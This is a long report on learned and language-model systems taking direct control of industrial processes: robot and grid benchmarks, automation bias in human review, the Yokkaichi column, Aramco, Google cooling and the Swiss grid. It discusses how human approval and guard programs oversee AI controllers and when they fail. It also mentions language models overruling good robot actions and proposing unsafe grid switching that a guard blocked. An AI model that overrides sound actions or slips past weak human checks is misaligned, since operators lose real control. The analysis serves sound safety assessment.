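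In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a simulated robot with 29 joints. For each of ten tasks, a model got five practice runs, kept only the notes and code it wrote, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 test runs, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41.

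Results varied widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all ten attempts at fitting a part onto a cart that arrives on a conveyor, while the tested models got only five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. A factory would hand over a specific job, such as the conveyor task, so the success rate for that job is more relevant than the average, though ten tests are very few for anything dangerous.

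The interface between a model and a machine matters about as much as the choice of model. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, tested slightly older models from Anthropic and other companies with several kinds of interface. When the models controlled a robot arm move by move, they completed 0 to 5.5 percent of kitchen tasks. They did much better when they gave high-level instructions to a separate network already trained to move the robot.

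One reason is that the models are slow. Balancing a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second, and the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so the researchers paused the simulator while each model worked. Most process plants allow far more time between commands. The oil cooler's setpoint might change every five minutes, which is at least 60 times as long as these models needed for one command. Language models are therefore likely to be used in plants first to write setpoints, while PID controllers still move the valves.

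In the same study, adding a language model to oversee the trained robot network made performance worse on tasks the network could already do, because the model sometimes overruled good actions. Earlier models eliminated most of the network's benefit this way, while the best current ones recover most of it. On tasks the network could not do alone, the strongest models already improved performance overall.

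Tests on industrial processes are fewer and smaller. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), a general-purpose language model running in the cloud controls two heaters in a closed loop. The heaters are real hardware, but they are part of a laboratory kit meant for teaching and experiments. The model proposes power settings, and other software agents check each proposal and request a new one if it looks wrong. After a fixed number of attempts, the system applies the best available proposal.

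*OperAItor* (2026) simulates a more realistic plant, which makes about four tonnes of acetone an hour and has eight control loops, 22 alarms and 11 independent safety functions. When a fault occurs, language-model agents diagnose it and choose a response. With no intervention, 18 of the fault scenarios stopped the plant and cost $399,000 in total. With agents built on three small models, stops fell to between five and eight, and the agents recovered $209,000 to $265,000, or roughly half to two-thirds of the loss.

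The test compared the models with doing nothing, but real plants have operators, and an operator who starts the standby pump when the main one fails would also beat that baseline. So the test shows that cheap language models can respond usefully to faults, but not that they do it better than the people or simple rules they might replace. They may also be too slow in some cases. *From Detection to Action* (2026) treats it as an open question whether agents can find corrective actions within a reasonable time, because plants mix gradual changes with sudden ones.

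Subrahmanyam and Choudhary's benchmark *FLARE* (2026) uses a tougher comparison, the best plan found for restoring power after a fault on a local distribution grid. The damaged section is already isolated, and the agent has to operate switches to reconnect as many customers as possible, with some of its information missing or wrong. Its score, called regret, is 0 if it matches that plan and 1 if it does no better than reconnecting no one.

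Over 78,750 episodes, five small open language models had average regrets between 0.082 and 0.148. Each model had a perfect regret of 0 in at least half of its episodes. But in the worst 5 percent of episodes, even the best model had a regret of 0.81 or higher, which made its performance there close to useless. Two conventional methods did better on noisy information, with average regrets of 0.054 and 0.060, compared with 0.089 for the best language model.

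The more important result concerns a guard, a separate program that checks the physics of each switching action before it happens. The guard blocked 15,706 actions, and when Subrahmanyam and Choudhary replayed them, 96.4 percent broke a limit, most often by overloading equipment. The models made an unsafe proposal about once every five or six episodes, and none reached the simulated grid. Frontier models would probably make fewer such mistakes, since all five models here are far behind the best of late 2026. But the guard would be worth having with any model, and it doesn't need a human to approve each action.

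### Permission, wiring and liability

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in the year to August 2026, and then to 43 percent in the next three months. This is the company's own index, and it covers robots rather than plant control. If plant control is improving similarly, a language-model trial from early 2026 is already a poor guide to what is possible.

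Control rooms change much more slowly. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes a language-model assistant for grid operators, designed at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. The assistant suggests actions and simulates their effects, but a person makes the final decision. Choi, Jain and colleagues explain that the system is not legally accountable and cannot carry out its own suggestions. They do not cite a risk that the model would choose badly.

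The second reason is slow to fix. Choi and colleagues note that upgrading a control room's software can take years. Operators also have to comply with thousands of pages of rules, including 1,926 pages in the North American reliability standard alone. Better test scores don't resolve the first reason, because they don't make any person or company willing to pay if a learned system blacks out a city. A later agent for power dispatch, GAIA, also only advises human dispatchers, who make the final decisions, according to *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026).

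I would not forecast when learned systems will be given control by extending a curve of benchmark scores. A jump from 25 to 43 percent matters a great deal at a site held back by the system's ability. But if the site is waiting on a software upgrade or an insurer, the jump changes almost nothing for years. Control could then pass quite suddenly once that wait ends, because the system will already have the ability.

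### Whether operators catch wrong advice

Giving a person the final decision is a safeguard only if that person notices bad advice. Experiments going back decades, mostly with pilots and doctors, give reason to doubt that people reliably do.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students perform a simulated flight task. One group had only the instruments, and another also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, the aided group responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for the unaided group. Participants also followed wrong recommendations that their own instruments contradicted, and researchers call both kinds of error automation bias.

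Inaccurate automated aids can mislead trained professionals too. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001), 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches while ice formed on the aircraft. Nine had no aid, nine had a display showing where the ice was, and nine had a command display telling them what to do. Accurate information helped both aided groups. When the information was inaccurate, both did worse than the pilots with no aid, and performance suffered particularly with the command display. A control-room system that recommends "open the valve to 60 percent" is similar to the command display.

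*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) pooled several studies in medicine and found that wrong computer advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by about 26 percent. The effect was smaller than in the flight task, so the size of the problem varies with the setting. More practice is apparently not enough to fix it. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that it appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention.

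Time pressure will often make all of this worse, but the evidence is complicated. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop et al., 2024), people solved logic puzzles with different kinds of AI help. Time pressure changed which kind of help was most useful, and people who tended to over-rely on the AI used the help differently from those who didn't. However, results from logic puzzles may not apply to operators running a refinery at night.

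Some invented numbers show what this means for a plant. Suppose a learned system makes 200 recommendations in a twelve-hour shift and 2 percent of them are wrong. A proper check takes two minutes and catches 80 percent of the errors it looks at. The operator approves everything else unread. The expected number of wrong moves that reach the equipment is then

E = n × p × (1 − c × d)

where n is the number of recommendations, p the share that are wrong, c the share that the operator checks and d the share of errors that a check catches.

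| Share of advice checked | Time spent checking | Wrong moves caught | Wrong moves carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, as in closed loop | 0 minutes | 0 | 4 |
| 5 percent | 20 minutes | 0.16 | 3.84 |
| 50 percent | 200 minutes | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| All | 400 minutes | 3.2 | 0.8 |

An operator who checks 5 percent of the advice prevents only 4 percent of the errors, so a plant nominally in advisory mode behaves almost exactly like one in closed loop. Checking all the advice prevents most of the errors but takes more than half the shift. An operator in charge of three such systems would need 20 hours per 12-hour shift to check everything.

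The acceptance rate, the figure a company is most likely to have, doesn't show whether an operator is catching the wrong recommendations. If four of a shift's 200 recommendations are wrong, a perfect operator would reject those four and accept the other 196, for a rate of 98 percent. A bored operator who rejected four at random would have the same rate but would stop a wrong move only about once every twelve shifts. The plant could tell the two apart by inserting known errors into the advice during simulator training and counting how many each operator catches.

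Even when operators approve without checking, the approval step still requires someone at the desk, and an operator who becomes suspicious can stop approving without having to find the off switch. These advantages are real but small on an ordinary day. A plant in the table's second row could drop the step with hardly any change in its error rate and save the operator 200 clicks a shift, so its managers could easily argue for dropping it.

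## Deployments in chemical plants, gas plants and cooling systems

The best-documented plant to stop requiring operators' approval is at Yokkaichi in Japan. Operators there spent six months typing a learned system's advice into the plant control system before the owner, ENEOS Materials, connected the learned system to the valves. ENEOS Materials makes synthetic rubber and was part of the chemical company JSR until April 2022. Google and the oil company Aramco have also put learned systems in direct control of working equipment, but they have published less about how they moved to direct control.

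### The column at Yokkaichi

The system runs part of a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat from the rest of the plant as possible, because steam had to make up any shortfall. Rain or a sudden change in air temperature could upset the balance. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall failing to automate the job with either the plant control system or advanced process control (APC).

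Yokogawa, which supplies the plant control system, proposed a trial of its own reinforcement-learning software. The project began in August 2020 with a government subsidy. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers built a simulator of the plant and let the software learn on it by trial and error. They then checked its choices against live data and past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong. They also asked veteran operators whether its instructions satisfied them. If the engineers couldn't explain what the model was doing, or the energy benefit was unclear, they retrained it.

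For the next six months, the software proposed valve positions, and operators typed in the ones they accepted. At one decision every 15 minutes, that would be about 17,500 proposals. Neither company's account gives the share that operators refused, which might have been the project's most useful number. Yoshiro Sakura, an ENEOS Materials manager who described the project at a Yokogawa conference in 2026, said the long review helped operators understand and trust the model.

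On 17 January 2022 the system began setting the two valves by itself. It ran for 35 days (840 hours) with no manual takeover and no off-specification product, and stopped on 21 February for a scheduled maintenance shutdown. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that the project required at least 30 days of control before that shutdown. The scheduled end strengthens the result because nobody could choose a flattering moment to stop the trial.

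A new version of the model started in April 2022 and ran for most of the following year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. In March 2023, Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the system, and that it used 40 percent less steam than manual control. By 2026, Sakura had reported more than four years of routine production without problems related to the model.

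The project therefore took 17 months to reach closed loop, including about six months in the advisory stage. Formal adoption came 14 months later, although the system had controlled the column for most of that time. A survey that counted only formally adopted systems would date the start of closed-loop control more than a year too late.

The system controls only two valves on one column, within rule-based limits, and the current model keeps the liquid level within 5 percent of its target. The plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators can stop the software and return to ordinary control. Hiroaki Kanokogi, one of the algorithm's inventors, said in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022) that operators still watch the column as they would under a PID controller.

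### How the software learns

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018 from a method for controlling robots. Each part of the name refers to a way of learning from few trials.

"Dynamic policy programming" keeps the software from changing its mind too abruptly. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible move in each situation. The software also estimates how much reward each move will eventually bring. Early estimates depend on little data and are often badly wrong, so a method that always switches to whichever move looks best can lurch from one bad policy to another. Cui (2017), in *Practical Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Complex Robot Systems with High Dimensional States*, explains the remedy, which is to subtract a penalty for change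 from the reward:

reward − (1/η) × KL(new policy ‖ old policy)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. It is zero if they are the same. The constant η determines how cheap change is. The best policy under this penalty has a simple form:

new probability of a move ∝ old probability × exp(η × estimated value of the move)

Suppose the liquid in the column is slightly too high, and the software can open a drain valve a little, leave it alone or close it a little. Each move starts with a probability of one third, and their estimated values are 2, 1 and 0. With η at 0.1, the new probabilities are 37, 33 and 30 percent. A method that always took the move with the highest estimate would go straight to 100 percent for opening the valve. Ten rounds with the same estimates would bring FKDPP's probabilities to 67, 24 and 9 percent. If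 the first estimate was wrong by chance, later rounds can correct the policy before it has moved far. *Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming* (2025) also describes a theoretical benefit, which is that the performance guarantee depends on the average error over the rounds instead of the largest error, as is usual.

The "kernel" part of the method is how the software stores its estimates. It keeps a selection of past samples and evaluates a new situation by its similarity to them. This requires far less storage than the simpler approach of covering every possible situation with a grid. For a simulated robot arm with five joints, the kernel method took fewer than 200 features, while Cui calculated that a grid with nine points per joint would require 1.24 million. On an arm with 40 joints, Cui's method succeeded in 77 percent of runs, while two kernel methods without the penalty for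 change succeeded in 22 and 2 percent. The penalty therefore seems to account for much of the method's success.

"Factorial" means the software splits up the choice of action. If four valves each have five possible moves, the software would have to evaluate 5⁴ = 625 combinations, but only 20 moves if it can treat each valve separately. In *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020) used a simulated chemical plant to test a close relative of FKDPP that splits the choice this way. It performed about as well as an advanced controller that had a model of the process. Splitting the choice probably matters much less at Yokkaichi, with two valves.

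Engineers still have to define the reward. Karthik Gopalakrishnan, a Yokogawa consultant, explains in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025) that the software loses reward as it moves away from the desired outcome. This penalty teaches the model to avoid certain operating conditions but doesn't prevent it from reaching them, so the separate rule-based limits at Yokkaichi are important.

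Yokogawa's main selling point for FKDPP is that it needs only about 30 learning trials. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with conventional reinforcement learning, which needs so many trials that running them on a real plant would be too risky and expensive. But the Yokkaichi model learned on a simulator, where a failed trial wastes only computing time. Faster learning would have done little to shorten the schedule, which also included building the simulator and six months of typing.

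At Yokogawa's sensor factory in Komagane, the learning software FKDPP trained on the real equipment. Kanokogi, in *Case Study*, explains that engineers chose a slow day during a production outage in early 2020 and let the software experiment with the air conditioning of the factory's clean rooms. After about 20 attempts it could run the system well enough for production, and over the year it cut use of liquefied petroleum gas by 3.6 percent. Kanokogi describes no stage in which people entered its advice by hand. Yokogawa both owned the factory and sold the software, and a failure would have cost money but probably not injured anyone, so this may be close to a learned system's shortest path to direct control.

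### What 840 clean hours can show

Zero takeovers in 840 hours sounds like strong evidence, but it leaves room for a fairly high takeover rate. If takeovers happen at random at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

P(none) = e^(−λT)

The chance of seeing no takeovers in T hours, if they occur at rate λ, falls to 5 percent when λT is about 3. The 95 percent upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/T, which for 840 hours is one takeover per 280 hours. A system that needed a takeover every 12 days on average would still have had about a 1 in 20 chance of running for 840 hours without one.

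Four years without a takeover would be much better evidence. That is about 35,000 hours, which would lower the upper bound on the takeover rate to one per 11,700 hours, or one every 16 months. However, Sakura reported four years without model-related problems, and an operator could still have switched the software off for another reason, such as a failed sensor. Maintenance shutdowns also reduce the total hours.

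The model has also changed. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa said the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown. The company later said that a new, more stable version started running after the shutdown of early 2022. It is unclear whether the two accounts describe the same event. Either way, hours of operation under an old version are only indirect evidence about a new one, and plant staff were working on another version when Yokogawa interviewed them.

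Safety standards require far lower failure rates. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, has four levels for functions that work continuously. Even the lowest requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and each higher level cuts that limit by a factor of ten. To demonstrate the lowest level with 95 percent confidence from its operating record alone, a plant would have to run for 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a dangerous failure, and demonstrating the third level would take 3,400 years.

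ENEOS Materials did not require its software to meet such a level. The column's interlocks keep it safe, and in Sakura's words "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". IEC 61511, a related standard for process plants, doesn't let engineers assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than once per 100,000 hours unless they build it as a safety system. The learned system counts as an ordinary control system, so the plant has to withstand its mistakes.

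A takeover also differs from a dangerous failure. Most takeovers are harmless, because an operator may step in out of unease or to try something else. During the 35 days at Yokkaichi, one member of staff received several calls from operators "asking if it was OK to stop the AI", which was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The run continued, so they evidently left it on. If three of them had stopped it, the record would show one takeover per 280 hours, even though the software had behaved the same way. The record of zero takeovers therefore partly reflects operators' willingness to call before stepping in.

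The opposite case, in which a controller fails dangerously and nobody notices in time to take over, is more worrying. Plant operators who want to know how safe their controller is should therefore also count how often an interlock trips, the rule-based limits block a command, or the level leaves its band.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the interlocks. If a controller makes a serious error once per 11,700 hours, no operator catches it, and the interlock fails to respond to one such error in 100, an accident would happen about once per 1.17 million hours, or 134 years. That might be acceptable for one column, but a thousand such columns would have an accident about every seven weeks. These assumptions are pessimistic, because the true error rate could be far lower, but four years without a serious error on one column can't rule them out.

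### A gas plant in Saudi Arabia

The next large step for FKDPP was at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant. In October 2025, Yokogawa announced that several coordinated agents were directly controlling the plant's acid gas removal unit (Yokogawa, 2025). Such units wash hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas with liquid amine, then clean the amine with steam for reuse. Too little amine or steam leaves the gas impure, and too much wastes energy.

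Yokogawa again trained the agents on a simulator, evaluated them and connected them to the plant control system. It introduced them in three phases, each covering more of the unit, until they controlled the core process. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* reports that the plant's interlocks stayed fully intact. In the initial results, amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15 percent and electricity use by about 5 percent.

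Several agents on one unit are harder to assess than one controller with two valves, because moves that are safe separately may be unsafe together. This could happen if one agent cuts the flow of amine while another cuts the steam. Yokogawa describes the agents as coordinated without explaining how, and Gopalakrishnan says they work independently while complementing each other.

The announcement gives no dates for the three phases and doesn't mention a period when the agents only advised operators, so the time from advice to control is unknown. It says a detailed evaluation is still under way. Yokogawa says operators intervene much less than before, which implies that they still intervene sometimes. In the same announcement, an Aramco senior vice president welcomed the "milestone" and spoke generally about industrial AI, but did not confirm the savings or describe what the agents may command.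 Aramco's confirmation is therefore weaker than that of ENEOS Materials, whose manager publicly explained the limits and the stages.

### Google's cooling systems

Google moved from advice to control earlier than either company. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, July 2016) described how machine learning could make the company's data centres more efficient. Engineers tested the machine learning recommendations by switching them on and off at a live data centre. *Machine Learning Reduces Google Data Center Cooling Bill by 40%* (ACHR News, 2016) reports that the energy used for cooling consistently fell by 40 percent when they were on.

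In August 2018, Gasparik, Gamble and Gao announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* that the system no longer needed people to carry out its recommendations. According to details quoted by ITWeb, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes, and neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The system then picks the actions that use the least energy within a set of safety constraints. The data centre's local control system checks those actions before carrying them out, and human operators supervise.

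Google probably moved from advice to direct control in less than the 25 months between its two announcements. MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers* reports that savings under direct control grew from 12 percent to about 30 percent over nine months. If those months came before the announcement, the system had control by November 2017 at the latest, about 16 months after Google published the results of the advisory stage. These percentages probably have a different baseline from the 40 percent reported in 2016, so they don't show that direct control saved less than advice did.

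The reason for the change was mundane. People had to put in too much effort to carry out the recommendations, as Packt Hub explains.

It is hard to tell from the press whether Google's best-known learned controller still has direct control, even though the company is so closely watched. Google and DeepMind later tested learned cooling control at other sites, but Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes Google's own system as one that "makes recommendations that human operators review and implement", with more automation planned. If this is correct, Google has at some point taken back the control it announced in 2018, at least at some sites. The magazine may equally have repeated an old description of the 2016 system.

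### Refineries, oil fields and a brewery

Evidence from refining is weaker because vendors often leave out the owner's name. In PTQ (2026), a consultant at the software company Imubit describes a reinforcement-learning controller for a reactor whose catalyst wears out over about a year. Running the reactor harder gives more product now but wears the catalyst out sooner. The controller runs the reactor hard while the catalyst is fresh and eases off later, and the consultant reports a gain of about 1.9 percent in total yield over the catalyst's life.

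Imubit's controllers start in advisory mode and switch to closed-loop control later, but the consultant names neither the site nor the dates. A chart in the article labels the optimised moves "potential", so it is unclear how many the controller made. This case shouldn't go into a count of plants until an owner confirms it.

Oil-field equipment seems to be further behind, at least for FKDPP. In 2025 Donepudi and colleagues, most of whom work for Yokogawa or its subsidiary KBC, listed separators and other upstream equipment among the applications still being explored. Gopalakrishnan also mentions an unnamed Japanese craft brewer that cut fermentation from 336 hours to 240 in a proof of concept. Breweries might well adopt learned control sooner than oil fields, because a shorter fermentation is easy to verify and a spoiled batch of beer is a small loss.

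### Where learned control goes first

ENEOS Materials chose its column because nothing else had worked there. Sakura said the company didn't want to replace PID or APC where they already worked well, so it looked for a process where operators still had to intervene often. PTQ (2025) describes the same role for the technology in general. The learned system at Yokkaichi took over from operators, who were tired of the task, rather than from an older automatic controller.

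This makes the handover easier to justify, but it also complicates how to interpret the results. The 40 percent saving in steam is relative to manual control. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning beats a well-designed conventional controller, because that column never had one. Some of the saving may come simply from using a machine that can adjust both valves at once, at any hour.

Hiroshi Tanoguchi, a Yokogawa vice president, estimates in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Digital Feature* (2023) that 50 to 70 percent of control points run without manual intervention. People still step in at the other 30 to 50 percent, which gives a rough idea of how far learned control could spread before it has to compete with older automation. Tanoguchi stresses that there are no accurate figures, and Yokogawa sells automation for these remaining points, so his estimate of their share could easily be too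 high. Many of them may need attention so rarely that nobody would pay for a simulator to automate them.

The cooling systems don't fit this pattern, because Google's data centres and the Komagane factory already had automatic controls that worked. Their owners wanted to save energy. Savings alone may justify learned control where mistakes do little harm, while chemical plant operators may adopt it only for problems that nothing else has solved. A handful of cases can't establish this, and it could change. Kanokogi claims that FKDPP settles a process faster than PID control without overshooting, and names furnaces and moulding machines as possible uses, which would put it in direct competition with PID.

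In every case with a named owner, the learned system works within limits that people set, and the existing protection stays in place. This is good engineering, and it also speeds up deployment. Proving that a learned system is safe by itself could take decades of operation without incident, but an owner who leaves the interlocks alone only has to show that the plant is at least as well protected as before. At Yokkaichi, the companies checked the model against Japanese government guidelines for AI reliability in plants. The project heads on both sides had served on the committee that wrote the guidelines, which surely helped, and few other plants could arrange that.

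Projects move fairly quickly once they start. Gopalakrishnan puts a typical deployment at one to two years, which fits the 17 months at Yokkaichi. He also thinks customers who wanted only advice a couple of years ago now accept closed-loop control, but he is a consultant who sells closed-loop systems, so he may mostly notice the customers who are willing.

Extending the software from one unit to others has taken much longer. JSR said in March 2022 that it would look into using it on other processes, and ENEOS Materials said the same a year later. Plant staff wanted to try it on the polymerisation plant downstream. In December 2025, nearly four years after the 35-day run, Gopalakrishnan said the company had started to look at other parts of the site. If this is typical, the time a single unit takes to move from advice to control is a poor guide to how fast a sector will change, because most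 of the delay comes before the next project begins.

### Successes make the news

Nearly everything known about these deployments comes from companies with a commercial interest in them. Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage of Sakura's talk and published the interviews with plant staff, in which one person puts the reliability of the model at "100%". The claim that Yokkaichi was a world first depends on surveys, one of which covered only publicly available information and so would have missed any unpublicized deployment.

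A count of announcements can also overstate how many systems are running, because owners can switch systems off without announcing it. Suppose vendors announce ten new closed-loop systems every year, and owners switch off a fifth of the existing ones every year. After five years, 50 systems will have been announced and 34 will be running. After ten years, 100 will have been announced and 45 will be running. The announced total will keep growing by ten a year, while the number running levels off at 50. The withdrawal rate is invented, but a fifth a year isn't extreme given how many APC applications have fallen out of use at some sites.

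Press releases can also undercount learned controllers, because an owner may keep one secret to protect an advantage over competitors or to avoid attracting hackers. The unnamed reactor and the unnamed brewery suggest that some owners at least prefer not to be named. A count of press releases is therefore a poor estimate of the number of systems in control, and it could be too high or too low. It is probably more misleading about trends, since withdrawals should become more common as systems age.

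The evidence for the Yokkaichi case is stronger than for the others, mainly because somebody from the owner's side spoke about it again four years later. Following up on every announced system in the same way would take little effort, since an interviewer would need to ask only whether the system still has control, for what share of operating hours, and when an operator last switched it off.

| Case | Advice began | Closed loop began | What the system commands | Bounds | Who attests it |
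|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | Announced July 2016 | Announced August 2018, probably in use by late 2017 | Cooling equipment | Safety constraints, with a second check by the local control system | Google, in Gasparik and colleagues; Data Centre Magazine describes advice only in 2026 |
| Yokogawa, Komagane | No advisory stage described | Early 2020 | Clean-room air conditioning | Required temperature and humidity | Kanokogi, for a company that is both vendor and owner |
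| ENEOS Materials, Yokkaichi | About July 2021 | 17 January 2022 | Two valves on a distillation column | Rule-based limits, level within 5 percent of target, interlocks active | The owner's manager, in Control Global |
| Aramco, Fadhili | Not stated | By October 2025, in three phases | Acid gas removal unit | Existing interlocks active; other limits not stated | Yokogawa, with a general statement from Aramco |
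| Unnamed site, Imubit | Before closed loop, no date | Not confirmed | How hard a catalytic reactor runs | Not stated | The vendor only, in PTQ |

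## Deployments in power grids, water works, nuclear plants and transport

A chemical company that lets a learned system control two valves mostly risks its own product, while grid operators, water companies and railways run networks that the public depends on. In grid control rooms, learned systems mostly forecast and advise. The clearest exception is in Switzerland, where software has activated balancing power without an operator's approval since 2025.

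### Balancing the Swiss grid

Electricity generation has to match consumption from moment to moment, or the grid's frequency drifts away from 50 hertz. When the two differ from the schedule, Swissgrid, which runs Switzerland's transmission grid, calls on power plants and consumers to make up the difference. *Flexibility is the new currency of the energy system*, by the Swiss power company BKW, describes three types of this adjustment, known as control power. Primary control reacts within milliseconds, secondary control follows a signal from Swissgrid within seconds, and tertiary control starts within minutes.

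Operators used to activate the slowest type of reserve themselves, so it is officially called the "manual" reserve. They had to estimate how large the imbalance would become and choose the cheapest way to cover it. Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* explains that operators had hardly any time for this analysis on busy days.

Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* describes how Swissgrid automated the activation of control energy. The idea came from several master's theses, and the first version of the software only made recommendations. Operators were sceptical and hardly used it, partly because it took up too much of their time, so Swissgrid brought interns into the control centre to help raise usage. The teams eventually agreed to try automation and put the autopilot into production between January and May 2025. It now determines how much control energy the grid needs, selects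 the cheapest offers and activates them, while operators regularly check the results.

Staff at Google's data centres also found it too much work to carry out the software's advice. An advisory tool that nobody uses can therefore be close to being given direct control. The interns make the usage rate hard to interpret, because it could rise without any operator trusting the tool more.

Swissgrid calls the whole system AI without explaining which parts are learned. The forecast of the coming imbalance probably is, while ordinary optimisation can choose the cheapest offers. Suppose the software forecasts a shortage of 120 MW for the next hour and has three offers of 50 MW each, at €90, €100 and €140 per megawatt-hour. It takes all of the first two and 20 MW of the third. If the real shortage is 80 MW, Swissgrid has paid €4,800 for energy it didn't need, and the faster secondary reserve has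 to cancel the surplus. No learned component chose an offer, but the forecast determined how much power Swissgrid bought, without human approval. That seems enough to count the autopilot as learned control, although a stricter definition would exclude it.

This was a fairly safe task to hand over because Swissgrid activates the slower reserve first and keeps the secondary reserve for critical situations. A moderate mistake therefore costs money and uses up some of the margin, though a large one during a real emergency would be worse. Swissgrid considers the pilot a success and is now expanding the autopilot into a family of products, but neither of its accounts gives the savings, the forecast errors or the number of times operators have overridden it.

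### Control rooms that only take advice

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) has a much more elaborate system with much less authority. Owners of power stations and lines need permission to take equipment out of service for maintenance, and someone has to check that each request is complete and won't leave the grid short of capacity. In 2025, CAISO began testing Genie, a language-model tool from the software company OATI, for this work. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, CAISO's account of the prototype, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan promised that Genie would only make suggestions and that operators would keep the final decision.

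Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports that the tool was in production by mid-2026. One software agent writes a nightly report on the next day's requests, another answers questions about procedures, and a third monitors critical outages as conditions change. The nightly run covers more than 500 requests in under eight minutes, and reviewers still have final authority. Khuhro, who works for OATI, attributes these results to a conference presentation by Gopakumar Gopinathan of CAISO. CAISO's own descriptions, including its *California ISO 2025 year in review*, date from the pilot stage.

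The software takes less than a second per request, while analysts take about 3.4 minutes, or some 40 hours a day for about 700 new requests. Khuhro doesn't report how much of that time the tool saves. If reviewers cut their check to one minute per request, they would save 28 hours a day but might miss more.

The dangerous error here is a bad request that the software fails to flag. Overall accuracy can hide such errors. In a teaching example by Dziho (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a model sorted 45 points on a test network into normal ones and ones at risk of abnormal voltage. It was right 84 percent of the time but missed 5 of the 21 points at risk. The panel that Khuhro describes recommended comparing such tools with older methods and keeping people as a second line of defence. But people may miss these errors too, because the students in Skitka's flight experiment often missed events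 that their computer aid did not report.

Genie, the software CAISO is piloting, processes maintenance paperwork. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* relays a claim that California will be the first state to "actively manage power outages with AI", which readers could take to mean that software restores power after a storm. A count of "AI-managed outages" should not treat Genie as control of breakers.

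Work at US research institutes comes a little closer to direct control of equipment. The national laboratory behind the eGridGPT assistant, now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies, has also built a tool that sorts alarms, which can arrive at 1,000 an hour. In an example from Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, the frequency is falling and the tool prompts the operator for a yes or no on redispatching the power stations. If the software then carries out the answer, this is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, at which the computer acts only if a person approves.

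Kroposki lists more automation, especially in emergencies, among the functions of future control rooms. Operators have the least time to act in emergencies, but learned systems have also had the least training on those conditions. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) lists obstacles including extreme cases that a model has never trained on and confidentiality agreements that keep grid data out of training. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, plans for AI to help operators notice problems, make decisions and take action, but Khuhro reports that EPRI's design preserves manual control.

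The US government is also paying for this kind of support. In July 2026 the Department of Energy selected 278 projects for its Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science and energy. One of its grid projects, GridFM, will receive $14.2 million, and ExecutiveGov reports that officials want it to help utilities plan and run the grid faster and more cheaply. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) likewise describes tools that support operators in real time. GridFM's funding is modest for a national grid, but Brookhaven Lab, which leads the project, lists Con Edison, National Grid and New York's grid operator among its partners. Such organisations hold the operating data that Choi finds missing, so their participation could matter more than the budget.

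European projects are also mostly advisory. LF Energy's *AINETUS* offers control rooms free software that uses reinforcement learning to recommend actions and explain them. Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026) presents a software agent that operates other software to run grid studies and reports the results to the operator, but doesn't operate switches.

Learned systems can still influence the equipment indirectly. Jacquemart (2026), in *Power Systems, Flexibility and AI*, writes that machine learning has replaced older statistical methods for forecasting French electricity demand. Scheduling the power stations of EDF, France's main generator, is a separate optimisation problem with about a million variables that must be solved in under three minutes. No operator can check that many variables in that time, so an error in a learned forecast could pass through the schedule unnoticed. Dziho lists another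 indirect use, dynamic line rating, which estimates how much current a line can safely carry in the current weather. If dispatch software uses a rating that is 10 percent too high, it may overload the line while staying within all its programmed limits.

### A county in Zhejiang

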